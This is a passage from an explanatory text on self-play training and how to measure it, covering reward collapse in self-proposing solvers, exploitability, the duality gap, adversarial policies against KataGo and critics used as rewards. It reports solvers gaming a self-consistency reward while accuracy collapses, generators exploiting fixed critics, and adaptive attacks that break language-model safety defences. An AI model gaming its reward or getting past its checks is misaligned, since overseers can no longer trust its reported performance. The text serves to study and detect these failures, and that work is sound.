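With the gate on, the solver learned Python almost as well from agreement with itself as from the true outputs. With the gate off, every Python run fell below 0.01, even when both players' payoffs used Python's output. In the runs with grounded solvers, the pool filled with programs whose output could change between runs or depended on details such as how Python displays decimals, so comparing an answer with one recorded output was a poor test of whether the solver understood the program.

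In the invented language, which can't produce ambiguous programs, the grounded solvers stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is sufficient without the gate, but that conclusion is too broad for this language. A grounded solver needs tasks with one definite answer, which either the gate or the language can guarantee. The gains in the invented language are also small. The test had 150 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04.

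### Full reward for wrong answers

The self-consistent solver failed in both languages. Suppose the correct answer to a task is 9. Of the solver's 16 answers, ten are 7, one is 9, and the other five are all different. Each 7 earns a reward of 10/16, or 0.625, and every other answer earns 1/16, or 0.0625. The training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.414, so the update makes 7 more likely and 9 less likely.

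Eventually all 16 answers are 7. Each earns the maximum reward of 1, which is also the average, so the gradient is zero. If the solver later answers 9 once, that answer earns 1/16 while the others earn 15/16, and the next update makes 9 less likely. The failure is therefore a stable equilibrium, and it is uninformative because the answers agree whether they are right or wrong.

The same reward worked with the gate on, probably because the model's most common answer to a clear task is correct more often than it is any particular wrong answer. An ambiguous task has no correct answer for the solver's answers to converge on. A solver can also agree with itself by giving answers that depend little on the task, which would explain why accuracy fell below its starting level.

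Giving the proposer access to the truth made the collapse faster. Pu and colleagues explain that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the solver can reach agreement in fewer steps. The proposer's knowledge affects only which tasks it writes, and the self-consistent solver still gets no extra reward for being right.

The collapse was faster, but the cause is less clear. The grounded proposer also produced ambiguous programs when Pu and colleagues paired it with a grounded solver, which fits poorly with the idea that it prefers clean ones. In the invented language, the run with the grounded proposer ended at 0.38 and the run with the ungrounded one at 0.18, so access to the truth did not make the final result worse there.

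### The gap between reward and accuracy

A developer who watches only the reward will mistake this failure for success, so Pu and colleagues measure how far the solver's self-consistency reward exceeds its true accuracy. Without the gate, this gap rose to about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps on Python, which means the solver earned nearly full reward while getting almost no answers right.

They also let the gate leak, admitting a share of the tasks that failed its check. With neither player grounded, a 5% leak raised the gap from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new output-prediction tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 at a 20% leak but only 0.004 at 40%. An average that included other kinds of coding task hid this collapse, because at the 40% leak it was still 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

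The gap is therefore an early warning of collapse, though a large gap doesn't always lead to it. Measuring the gap requires some tasks with known answers. Absolute Zero gets these answers from Python. In R-Zero, someone has to use a source other than the solver to get correct answers to a sample of questions.

### Proposers that repeat themselves

A proposer can pass a validity check by writing the same valid task again and again. It is rewarded for tasks that are hard for the current solver, so it can collapse onto a few patterns, as image generators and attackers do. R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, but only within the current batch. A proposer can therefore repeat questions from earlier batches, or reword a problem about chickens and rabbits as one about cars and wheels that needs the same equations.

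R-Diverse closes both loopholes. A language model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, with neutral names for the variables. The system compares these programs instead of the wording, and penalizes similarity to questions from all earlier iterations. It also mixes old questions into the solver's training, so that the solver keeps its earlier skills. These are the averages on seven mathematics benchmarks:

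| Model | Before | R-Zero, 3 iterations | R-Zero, 5 iterations | R-Diverse, 3 iterations | R-Diverse, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

On the smaller model, R-Zero lost almost all its gains. The share of R-Zero's questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%, while R-Diverse's share fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory of earlier questions lowered R-Diverse's score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing questions by their wording lowered it by 2.1.

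Dineen and colleagues found that R-Zero's proposer lost most of its variety between the first and second iterations, while a measure of repeated wording stayed flat. Their remedy, vocabulary dropout, blocks a random part of the proposer's vocabulary and changes the blocked part with every batch, so the proposer cannot rely on a fixed template. They train the solver on the proposer's stated answer instead of the majority vote.

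After five iterations with a quarter of the vocabulary forbidden, the 8B solver averaged 43.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Without this restriction it averaged 39.4%, barely above the untrained model's 38.9%. Most of the 4.4-point gain came from three competition benchmarks with large sampling errors, and the score on MATH500 fell slightly. For the 4B solver, forbidding a quarter of the vocabulary lowered the average from 38.3% to 36.5%, while forbidding 15% raised it to 39.3%.

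To test the effect of the questions separately from the rest of the loop, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs with vocabulary dropout and with ordinary R-Zero, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a new 4B model on each set. The model averaged 41.3% with the vocabulary dropout questions and 38.2% with the ordinary R-Zero questions. This is better evidence that variety helps, because every answer in both sets had passed the same outside check.

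Variety did not make the proposer's answers more reliable. In every version, the share of correct answers fell from 56–81% in the first iteration to about 32–39% in the last. Disagreement among the solver's answers can mean that a question is hard or that it makes no sense, and R-Zero's payoff does not distinguish between the two.

### Checks before and during training

As with attackers and defenders, the first thing to check before training is how much reward trivial strategies would get. Under a self-consistency reward, a solver that answers 0 to everything gets the maximum. If the proposer's reward is $1 - s$, where $s$ is the solver's success rate, with no exception for impossible tasks, the proposer maximizes its reward by setting only impossible tasks.

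The gate itself needs testing, with deliberately faulty tasks mixed in. Running a program twice is a weak check for randomness. A program that gives one output 90% of the time and another 10% of the time has an 82% chance of giving matching outputs in two runs, and a 35% chance in ten. For generated games, a second implementation by a different model can reveal rules that the first got wrong.

To show what self-play adds, the developer also needs to compare the self-play model with other models. These include the base model under several prompt formats, an ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, and a model distilled from the same teacher on ordinary problems.

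During training, the most useful number is the gap between reward and accuracy on tasks with known answers. These tasks should be of the same kind as the training tasks, since a broad average can hide a collapse. The length of the solver's reasoning is easy to track and would have revealed the failure of SPIRAL when it was trained without baselines. Checks for repetition should start with the first iteration and compare how new questions are solved with how questions from all earlier iterations were solved. Saved copies of the solver let the developer return to an earlier version if later iterations make it worse, as they did in R-Zero.

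The share of proposals that enter the training pool shows when the proposer is running out of useful tasks. In Pu and colleagues' run with a strict gate and no grounded payoffs, this share eventually fell below 1%. Loosening the gate to allow a 5% leak after 150 steps did not help. Accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under the strict gate. They suggest adding tasks from outside instead.

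## Measuring progress when the training loss does not show it

Pu and colleagues detected their solver's collapse by comparing its reward with its accuracy on tasks with known answers. Go programs and image generators have no known answers to check against, so their developers have to measure progress another way. The most demanding test is to freeze the finished model and train a new opponent against it. In Go, opponents trained this way beat a superhuman program in almost every game, although these same opponents lose to human amateurs.

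### Why the players' own scores stay flat

Li and colleagues point out that a model playing both sides of a zero-sum game always has an average score of zero. A weak model therefore gets the same average score as a strong one.

A GAN's payoff can change during training, but *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs* (Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, 2018) calls its curve largely uninformative, because each network can undo the other's progress. Suppose the payoff stays at −1.386, the value of the game, in the earlier GAN whose data fall into four equally common clusters. The generator may have matched the data, or it may be producing a single cluster while the critic outputs ½ for everything. Both networks can also improve steadily while the payoff stays flat at some other value.

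### Exploitability

Exploitability is the value of the game minus the payoff a strategy gets against the best response to it. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This player averages 0 against a copy of itself. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the player loses 0.25 points per round on average. Paper is the best response, because the opponent would average 0 by always playing rock and −0.25 by always playing scissors. The value of the game is 0, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. A player who always chose rock would have an exploitability of 1, and one who chose all three equally often at random would have an exploitability of 0.

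A match against a strong opponent does not measure how exploitable an agent is. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) used a standard reinforcement-learning method to train an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. A strategy very close to an equilibrium won 0.72 points per game against this agent, while a best response would have won about 2.4. The agent was slightly more exploitable than one that picked its actions at random. The equilibrium strategy did not adapt to the agent's mistakes, so the match hid most of the agent's weakness.

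A program has to go through the whole game tree to calculate exploitability exactly. This is barely feasible for one form of poker with about $10^{14}$ decision points, and impossible in practice for Go, which has about $10^{170}$.

### Training an approximate best response

For large games, Timbers and colleagues freeze the agent and train a new agent to beat it. Freezing the agent turns the game into an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. When the new agent searches ahead, it uses the frozen agent's policy to predict the replies. A best response wins at least as much against the frozen agent as any other opponent does, so the new agent's average winnings are a lower bound on a best response's.

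In two games small enough to check, neural networks trained this way recovered between 86% and 97% of the exact figure. The bound was looser in a simplified form of Texas hold'em against a player who always calls. There, the trained opponent recovered only 69% of what a best response would win, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule recovered 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent recovered 99% and the older method 65%. A developer can get a tighter bound by trying several methods and keeping the highest result.

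The search for an exploit sometimes fails even when the model can be beaten. When Timbers and colleagues attacked their own chess program, they could exploit its network after 50,000 training steps but not after 100,000 or more. Yet without searching over moves, the program still could not beat the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess engine. Timbers and colleagues think the attacking agent never won a game, so it had no reward to learn from.

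Training an opponent also takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker it took 150 seconds, while the exact calculation took 30 microseconds. For chess and Go it took 68 specialized processors a full day. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computation. It trains no opponent and searches for game situations in which an agent fails.

Exploitability does not measure how hard a weakness is to find. A chess program that loses only to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also recording how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

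### The duality gap

For a GAN, the same idea applies to both networks. With $V(G, D)$ for the payoff that the critic $D$ raises and the generator $G$ lowers, the duality gap is

$$\mathrm{DG}(G, D) = \max_{D'} V(G, D') - \min_{G'} V(G', D).$$

The duality gap is the total that the two networks could gain if each switched to its best response while the other stayed fixed. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The table shows the gap for three pairs of networks on the four-cluster data.

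| Generator | Critic | Payoff | With the best critic | With the best generator | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the data | ½ everywhere | −1.386 | −1.386 | −1.386 | 0 |
| Only cluster D | ½ everywhere | −1.386 | −0.626 | −1.386 | 0.76 |
| Matches the data | 0.6 on A and B, 0.4 on C and D | −1.427 | −1.386 | −1.630 | 0.24 |

The loss curve cannot separate the first two pairs, but the gap can. Grnarova and colleagues prove that for networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is zero only if the generator matches the data. They estimate it as follows:

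1. Divide the data into one part for training, one for finding opponents and one for testing.
2. Freeze the generator and train a copy of the critic against it for a fixed number of steps.
3. Freeze the original critic and train a copy of the generator against it in the same way.
4. Compute both payoffs on the test data and subtract the second from the first.

When a GAN kept switching between clusters, the estimated gap was large and swung widely. When another GAN settled on generating a single class of handwritten digit, the gap was steady but stayed above zero. A developer therefore has to check both the gap's level and its trend. In a third experiment, the gap was small until about 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed, so a developer could have used the rise to decide when to stop training.

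In the last row of the table, the gap is positive although the generator is perfect, because the critic is bad. A developer who cares only about the generator can use just the gap's first term, which is the generator's payoff against the best critic. For a GAN trained without regularization on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, this term had a correlation of 0.88 with a common measure of image quality. The full gap had a correlation of 0.32, perhaps because the critic was getting worse while the generator improved.

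*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (2020) notes that computing the exact gap is NP-hard. The estimate relies on copies of the networks that train for a limited time and may miss better responses, so it tends to be too low. A copy of the critic also can't detect differences between real and generated data that the original is too small to detect. If the game has no equilibrium between single networks, the true gap never reaches zero, however good the generator is.

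### Scores computed from samples

To compute the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the score reported for R3GAN, a program records the activations of a hidden layer in an image classifier for both real and generated images. It then treats each set of activations as a Gaussian distribution, with means $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ and covariances $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$, and computes

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

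With a single activation, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If that activation is −1 for half the real images and +1 for the other half, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A generator whose images have activations that follow a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation gets a perfect FID of 0, even though most of its images have activations that no real image has.

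Sampling error also raises the score. For two samples of 100 values from the same distribution with standard deviation 1, the squared difference between their means is 0.02 on average, not 0. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are computed from the same number of images.

Another weakness of FID is that its classifier was trained on ordinary photographs. Grnarova and colleagues compared FID with the duality gap on a GAN that imitates simulations of how matter is distributed in the universe. FID's correlations with three statistics that cosmologists use were only 0.21 to 0.40, compared with 0.38 to 0.71 for the duality gap. FID did well on natural images, where it detected missing kinds of image, invented kinds and loss of variety within a kind. The older Inception score missed the last two.

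A generator that merely repeats its training photographs can have an excellent FID. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) describes a set of three scores that would reveal this copying. Two are versions of precision and recall, and the third is the share of samples that are not copies.

### What ratings miss

Elo predicts every match from the difference between two ratings, so it cannot represent a cycle, such as one where player A always beats B, B always beats C, and C beats A in 97% of their games. If each pair plays equally often, A wins 51.5% of its games, B 50% and C 48.5%. Their ratings come out almost equal, so Elo predicts nearly even odds for every pairing, although one player in each pairing wins at least 97% of the games.

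A rating can also hide losses to a rare opponent. If only one in a thousand of A's games is against C, A's losses to C barely affect its rating. The rating is then a fair summary of how A does against the other players, but it doesn't show that A loses to C.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman one

In Go, A is a superhuman program, B is a human amateur and C is a network that researchers trained to beat A. The method goes back to 2020, when Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against agents that had learned by self-play to control simulated humanoids. Those agents were below human level, so they might have lost only because they were not very good. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested the method on KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo had learned by self-play for the equivalent of more than 15,000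 days on one GPU.

The adversary could only make legal moves. It could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Wang and colleagues started it from random weights and had it play frozen versions of KataGo, first early ones and later stronger ones that searched further ahead. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would not just imitate KataGo. In its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

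The first adversary exploited the scoring rules for computer Go. It induced KataGo to pass, then passed too, which ended the game while the adversary had more points. Wang and colleagues then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the attack on the patched program and got a second adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The table shows results against KataGo without the patch. The amount of search is the number of times KataGo visits positions in its search tree before each move.

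| Adversary | KataGo's search | Games the adversary won | Its training compute, relative to KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | None | 99.9% | 0.13% |
| Ring | None | 100% of 1,000 | 14% |
| Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 | 14% |
| Ring | 1 million | 82% of 50 | 14% |
| Ring | 10 million | 72% of 50 | 14% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helps, but it is not a practical defence, because ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at 99% until late in the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

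People could repeat the attack. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. Other players have since used the ring against several other leading programs. The adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat two of these programs in 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

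If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averaged about 0.95 per game against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The value of Go is 0 when averaged over both colours, so if the adversary played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is at least about 0.95. The maximum is 1, for a player who always resigns. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman against ordinary opponents, but it still lost nearly every game to an opponent trained to beat it.

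This result also qualifies the idea that good players of real games rarely form cycles. An opponent that loses to amateurs would not appear in a pool of strong players, and KataGo would not meet it in games against itself.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a version with only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and the adversary won 47% of 400 games against it at 4,096 visits.

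Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. For one, they trained an adversary, trained KataGo against it, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the vulnerability. They trained new adversaries against each defended program.

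| Defence | New adversary's method | Program's search | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, late 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Special positions, late 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Special positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
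| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift adversary, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones, needed 6% as much compute as the program it beat. The last adversary from the nine rounds needed 26%, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%.

The nine rounds show how a developer could be misled. After each round, KataGo with even a little search won nearly every game against the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones. Tests against those eight adversaries would have suggested that the defence worked. The new adversaries mostly used variations on the ring. According to Tseng and colleagues, a person finds these variations about equally easy to handle, but KataGo did not generalize from one to the next.

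The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after much more training. Learning to resist a fixed attack also took relatively little compute, as the attacks used 18 times as much as the defence over the nine rounds. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers find a way to produce them with less compute.

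The transformer lost too, so the convolutional design is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent that plays the same way never exposes a mistake they share. They suggest PSRO or DeepNash's method might discover such attacks during training, but they did not test either.

### Language models and attackers who adapt

For image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already called for testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is final and with knowledge of how it works. The paper likens a final attack of this kind to an evaluation on test data. It also recommends scoring each image by whichever of several attacks is strongest against it. If two attacks fool the classifier on different halves of the images, each has a success rate of only 50%, but together they succeed on every image.

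Many developers of defences for language models have tested them against fixed collections of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero. The methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. In the subset of cases used to compare automated search with the contestants, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case.

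Defences trained on recorded attacks did no better. One had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed benchmark, which rose to 96% under an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues point to image classifiers, where training gave real robustness only if it kept generating new attacks, and only against the kinds of attack it generated. This favours methods such as Self-RedTeam and AdvGame over training on a fixed list, but doesn't guarantee that they will work, since one of the 12 defences had been trained on opposed objectives and also failed.

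Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power to test whether each defence could be broken at all, so these rates do not predict how often ordinary users would succeed. Tests with fixed attacks are still useful as a baseline, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The HarmBench rates for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame are such a baseline.

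A failed adaptive attack needs checking as well. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), an attack built for a particular defence is probably badly designed if it does no better than one that ignores the defence. Automatic judges can also be wrong about which attacks succeeded, so Nasr and colleagues checked theirs by hand.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) found a similar pattern in software repair. An AI attacker and an AI defender took turns on the same code, and the attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair stopped the original attack, but the attacker then found a way around the repair.

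### Choosing a measure

A developer can run the measures that take less time or compute throughout training and save the rest for the end. The developer should also keep at least one adversary out of development, because once a model has trained against an adversary, its results against that adversary no longer indicate how well it would do against a new one.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
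|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play score or GAN loss | Some sudden failures | Progress, stalemate and collapse | None |
| Exact exploitability | The worst possible average loss | How hard that loss is to bring about | A pass through the whole game tree |
| Trained best response | Weaknesses, and the compute needed to find them | Weaknesses that the training fails to find | Minutes in a small game, thousands of GPU-days in Go |
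| Duality gap | Cycling and stable collapse | Faults that the copied networks cannot find | Brief training of two networks at each check |
| FID | Poor quality and lost variety in natural images | Copying, and differences beyond means and covariances | A pretrained classifier and a large sample |
| Elo rating | Average strength against a pool of players | Cycles and rare opponents | Many games |
| Fixed set of attacks | Weaknesses that are already known | New attacks | Low |
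| Adaptive attackers, including people | New weaknesses in a particular defence | Anything beyond the attackers' skill and budget | High, and again after every change to the defence |

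## Using a trained critic: as a reward and as a later check

While a generator is training, a critic's score can serve as the reward when nobody knows how to write one down, as with good poetry. Several recent systems train language models this way. A critic that keeps learning is harder to exploit than a fixed one. After training, the same critic is usually a poor choice for an overseer who wants to check new outputs.

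### Imitating an expert

Suppose a developer wants a simulated robot to walk and has only recordings of an expert walking. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action in each situation. The network's small errors then lead it into situations the recordings don't cover, where it makes larger errors.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a critic instead. Let $D(s,a)$ be the critic's estimate of the probability that the learner, not the expert, took action $a$ in situation $s$. The critic raises this payoff and the learner lowers it:

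$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learner}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))].$$

The critic's gradient can pass back through an image generator's output, but not through the physics simulator that determines an action's consequences here. Ho and Ermon therefore use reinforcement learning to lower the total of $\log D(s,a)$ over an episode. An action adds −0.11 to the total if the critic assigns a 90% probability that it came from the learner, and −2.30 if the critic assigns only 10%. Because the total matters, the learner also avoids actions that score well immediately but lead to situations where it no longer resembles the expert.

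The method was tested on nine control tasks. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, the learner matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed less data on one task, Reacher. The adversarial method needs few recordings of the expert but a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as it took to train the expert on the true cost function.

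### Copying a teacher from its text

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to language models. The expert is OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the student sees only the text of its answers. The critic starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a score. For a prompt with teacher answer $y_t$ and student answer $y_s$, the critic minimizes

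$$-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big),$$

while the student learns by reinforcement to raise $D(y_s)$. The next table compares this with plain imitation of the same answers. GPT-4o gave the scores, and the last three columns are averages over three test sets unlike the training prompts.

| Student | Chat prompts: before | Imitation | With critic | Other prompts: before | Imitation | With critic |
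|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

The critic helped every student, while imitation alone barely improved the Qwen models on unfamiliar prompts. The largest student outscored the teacher, which scored 51.7 on the chat prompts and 49.8 on the others. The score therefore measures GPT-4o's preferences rather than closeness to the teacher. When people compared the answers, they preferred the critic-trained student more than half the time and its rival less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons.

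Ye and colleagues also tried a fixed critic. They trained the student by imitation, froze it, and trained the critic on its answers for two passes through the data. They then froze the critic and used its score as the student's reward. After around 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. With a critic that kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A fixed critic was trained only on answers from an earlier version of the student, so if the student finds a new kind of answer that the critic overrates, the score is never corrected.

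The critic's initial training also matters. Without it, the 7B student scored 49.0 on the chat prompts, slightly below plain imitation. When Ye and colleagues instead skipped the student's initial imitation, the student scored 49.7. They think the critic could then tell the two models apart too easily, which resembles the perfect-critic problem in image generators.

Two papers from September 2026 look for weak points in this method. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* shows that the critic's reward depends on which student answers the critic was trained on, and adds persistent comparisons to make the reward steadier. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* attributes the main difficulty to the step that turns the critic's scores into a training signal for the student.

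### Learning to reason from worked answers

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses a critic to teach reasoning on tasks where no program can check the answer. Its system, RARO, needs only questions paired with expert answers. One network both answers the questions and acts as the critic, and it writes out its reasoning in both roles.

At first the critic saw a single answer and had to say whether it came from the expert. As the answers improved, this critic drifted towards guessing, so an answer's reward became close to a coin flip and training was unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore show the critic an expert answer and a model answer together, and let it declare a tie:

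| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Answering model's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the model's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ | $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ |

Both tie rewards lie between 0 and 1. A critic that is right with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average by picking an answer, so it earns more by declaring a tie whenever $p$ is below $\tau_{\text{crit}}$. With $\tau_{\text{crit}} = 0.6$, for example, it should pick only when it is more than 60% sure. If the two tie rewards add to 1, the players' interests remain exactly opposed. When the answers are equally good, the model gets the same reward every time, which carries no information but adds no noise.

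The critic also trains on stored pairs from all earlier stages, so that it can still detect faults the model has stopped making. Cai and colleagues compared RARO with other methods that learn without a checker, such as imitation and preference training. RARO was 13.7 points more accurate on Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, and 8.2 points more accurate on general mathematics. On poetry, its win rate against expert poems was 19.1 points higher, as judged by GPT-5. On Countdown, RARO nearly matched reinforcement learning with a true checker, which is the most direct evidence that the critic was a good substitute for one.

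### Checking the faults a critic names

In RLAC, a system by Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), the critic must name one specific fault in an output, which a score alone would not identify, and an outside check determines whether the fault is real. For a biography, the critic identifies a claim as false, and a program compares the claim with Wikipedia. For code, the critic proposes a test that it predicts the code will fail. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

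An output is correct only if it meets every requirement, and that is the same as meeting the one it is most likely to fail. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if output $a$ for prompt $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. The game is then

$$\max_{\text{generator}}\; \min_{\text{critic}}\; \mathbb{E}\,[R(s,a,c)].$$

If a critic were perfect, only what it picked out would need checking, and even an imperfect critic greatly reduces the number of checks. On eight-sentence biographies, RLAC raised the share of correct claims by Qwen3-8B from 0.653 to 0.889 with 77,000 checks. A method that verified every claim reached 0.867 with 439,000 checks, and a fixed reward model reached 0.723. The test used only 50 people's biographies, so the reduction in checks is better established than the gain in accuracy. In programming, RLAC averaged 56.6 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 55.9 for reinforcement learning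 with a full set of tests and 55.1 before training. RLAC ran 192,000 tests and the full-test method ran 7.86 million.

Wu and colleagues also compared a trained critic with a frozen one, and with a trained critic whose faults a random verdict confirmed or rejected. These results are for Qwen3-4B, per biography:

| Version | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
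| Random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 0.607 |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

Training against a critic achieved nothing when the critic's verdicts were random. The comparison between the last two rows is less clear than Wu and colleagues suggest. They regard the higher share of correct claims with the frozen critic as superficial because that generator wrote fewer claims. But the generator trained with the trained critic made 1.1 more false claims as well as 3.8 more correct ones. A reader who minds one false claim more than four missing true ones would prefer the biographies produced with the frozen critic.

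The critics differed more. By the end of training, about 81% of the claims that the frozen critic named were in fact true, compared with about 60% for the trained critic. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The resulting models solved 92.1% and 93.3% of HumanEval's 164 problems, a difference of two problems.

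This, together with the runaway answers in Ye and colleagues' experiment, is good evidence that a generator learns to get past a fixed critic. It is less certain how much a trained critic improves the final model, but the improvement probably depends on how long training lasts.

### Why the last critic makes a poor checker

If training succeeds completely, a critic that compares real outputs with generated ones gives them all the same score. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the imitation critic unsuitable as a lasting reward. Training usually stops earlier, but the final critic still has three weaknesses as a checker. First, the generator was trained to produce outputs that this critic scores highly. Second, the critic was trained mostly on recent outputs, so it may no longer detect faults that the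 generator dropped long ago but another model might still make. Third, its score reflects how the generator differs from the expert, which can have little to do with whether a particular answer is right.

RARO's critic is also limited because it compares each answer with an expert's. An overseer who already had the expert's answer to a new question would need a critic less.

RLAC's critic must always report a fault, so when the generator makes no mistakes, every report is false and the critic gets no reward. The faults it reports are useful only together with the outside check.

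### Changing the objective so that the critic keeps information

The critic in a GAN has to become flat because its score is the only thing that moves the generator. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*, add a second force that balances the critic's:

$$\max_{c}\,\min_{p_{\text{gen}}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{gen}}}[c(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[c(x)] + K(p_{\text{gen}}).$$

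The critic $c$ gives each image a cost, which should be low for real images. The new term $K$ depends only on the generator. In the main version it is $\sum_x p_{\text{gen}}(x)\log p_{\text{gen}}(x)$, the negative of the entropy, so the generator gains by spreading its output widely. At the optimum the generator still matches the data, but for every image that occurs in the data the critic's cost is

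$$c^*(x) = -\log p_{\text{data}}(x) + \text{constant}.$$

The forces cancel in the earlier example with 50% cats, 30% dogs and 20% horses. Leaving out the constant, the critic's scores are 0.69, 1.20 and 1.61, where lower is better. By making slightly more cats and fewer horses, the generator would improve its average score by 0.92 per unit of probability moved. But its output would become less varied, and the entropy term would offset this improvement exactly. The generator therefore stays at the data's proportions, although the critic prefers cats.

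Adding the same term to an ordinary GAN doesn't work, because the GAN's best critic is a fixed function of the ratio between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$. It is therefore still constant whenever the two distributions match.

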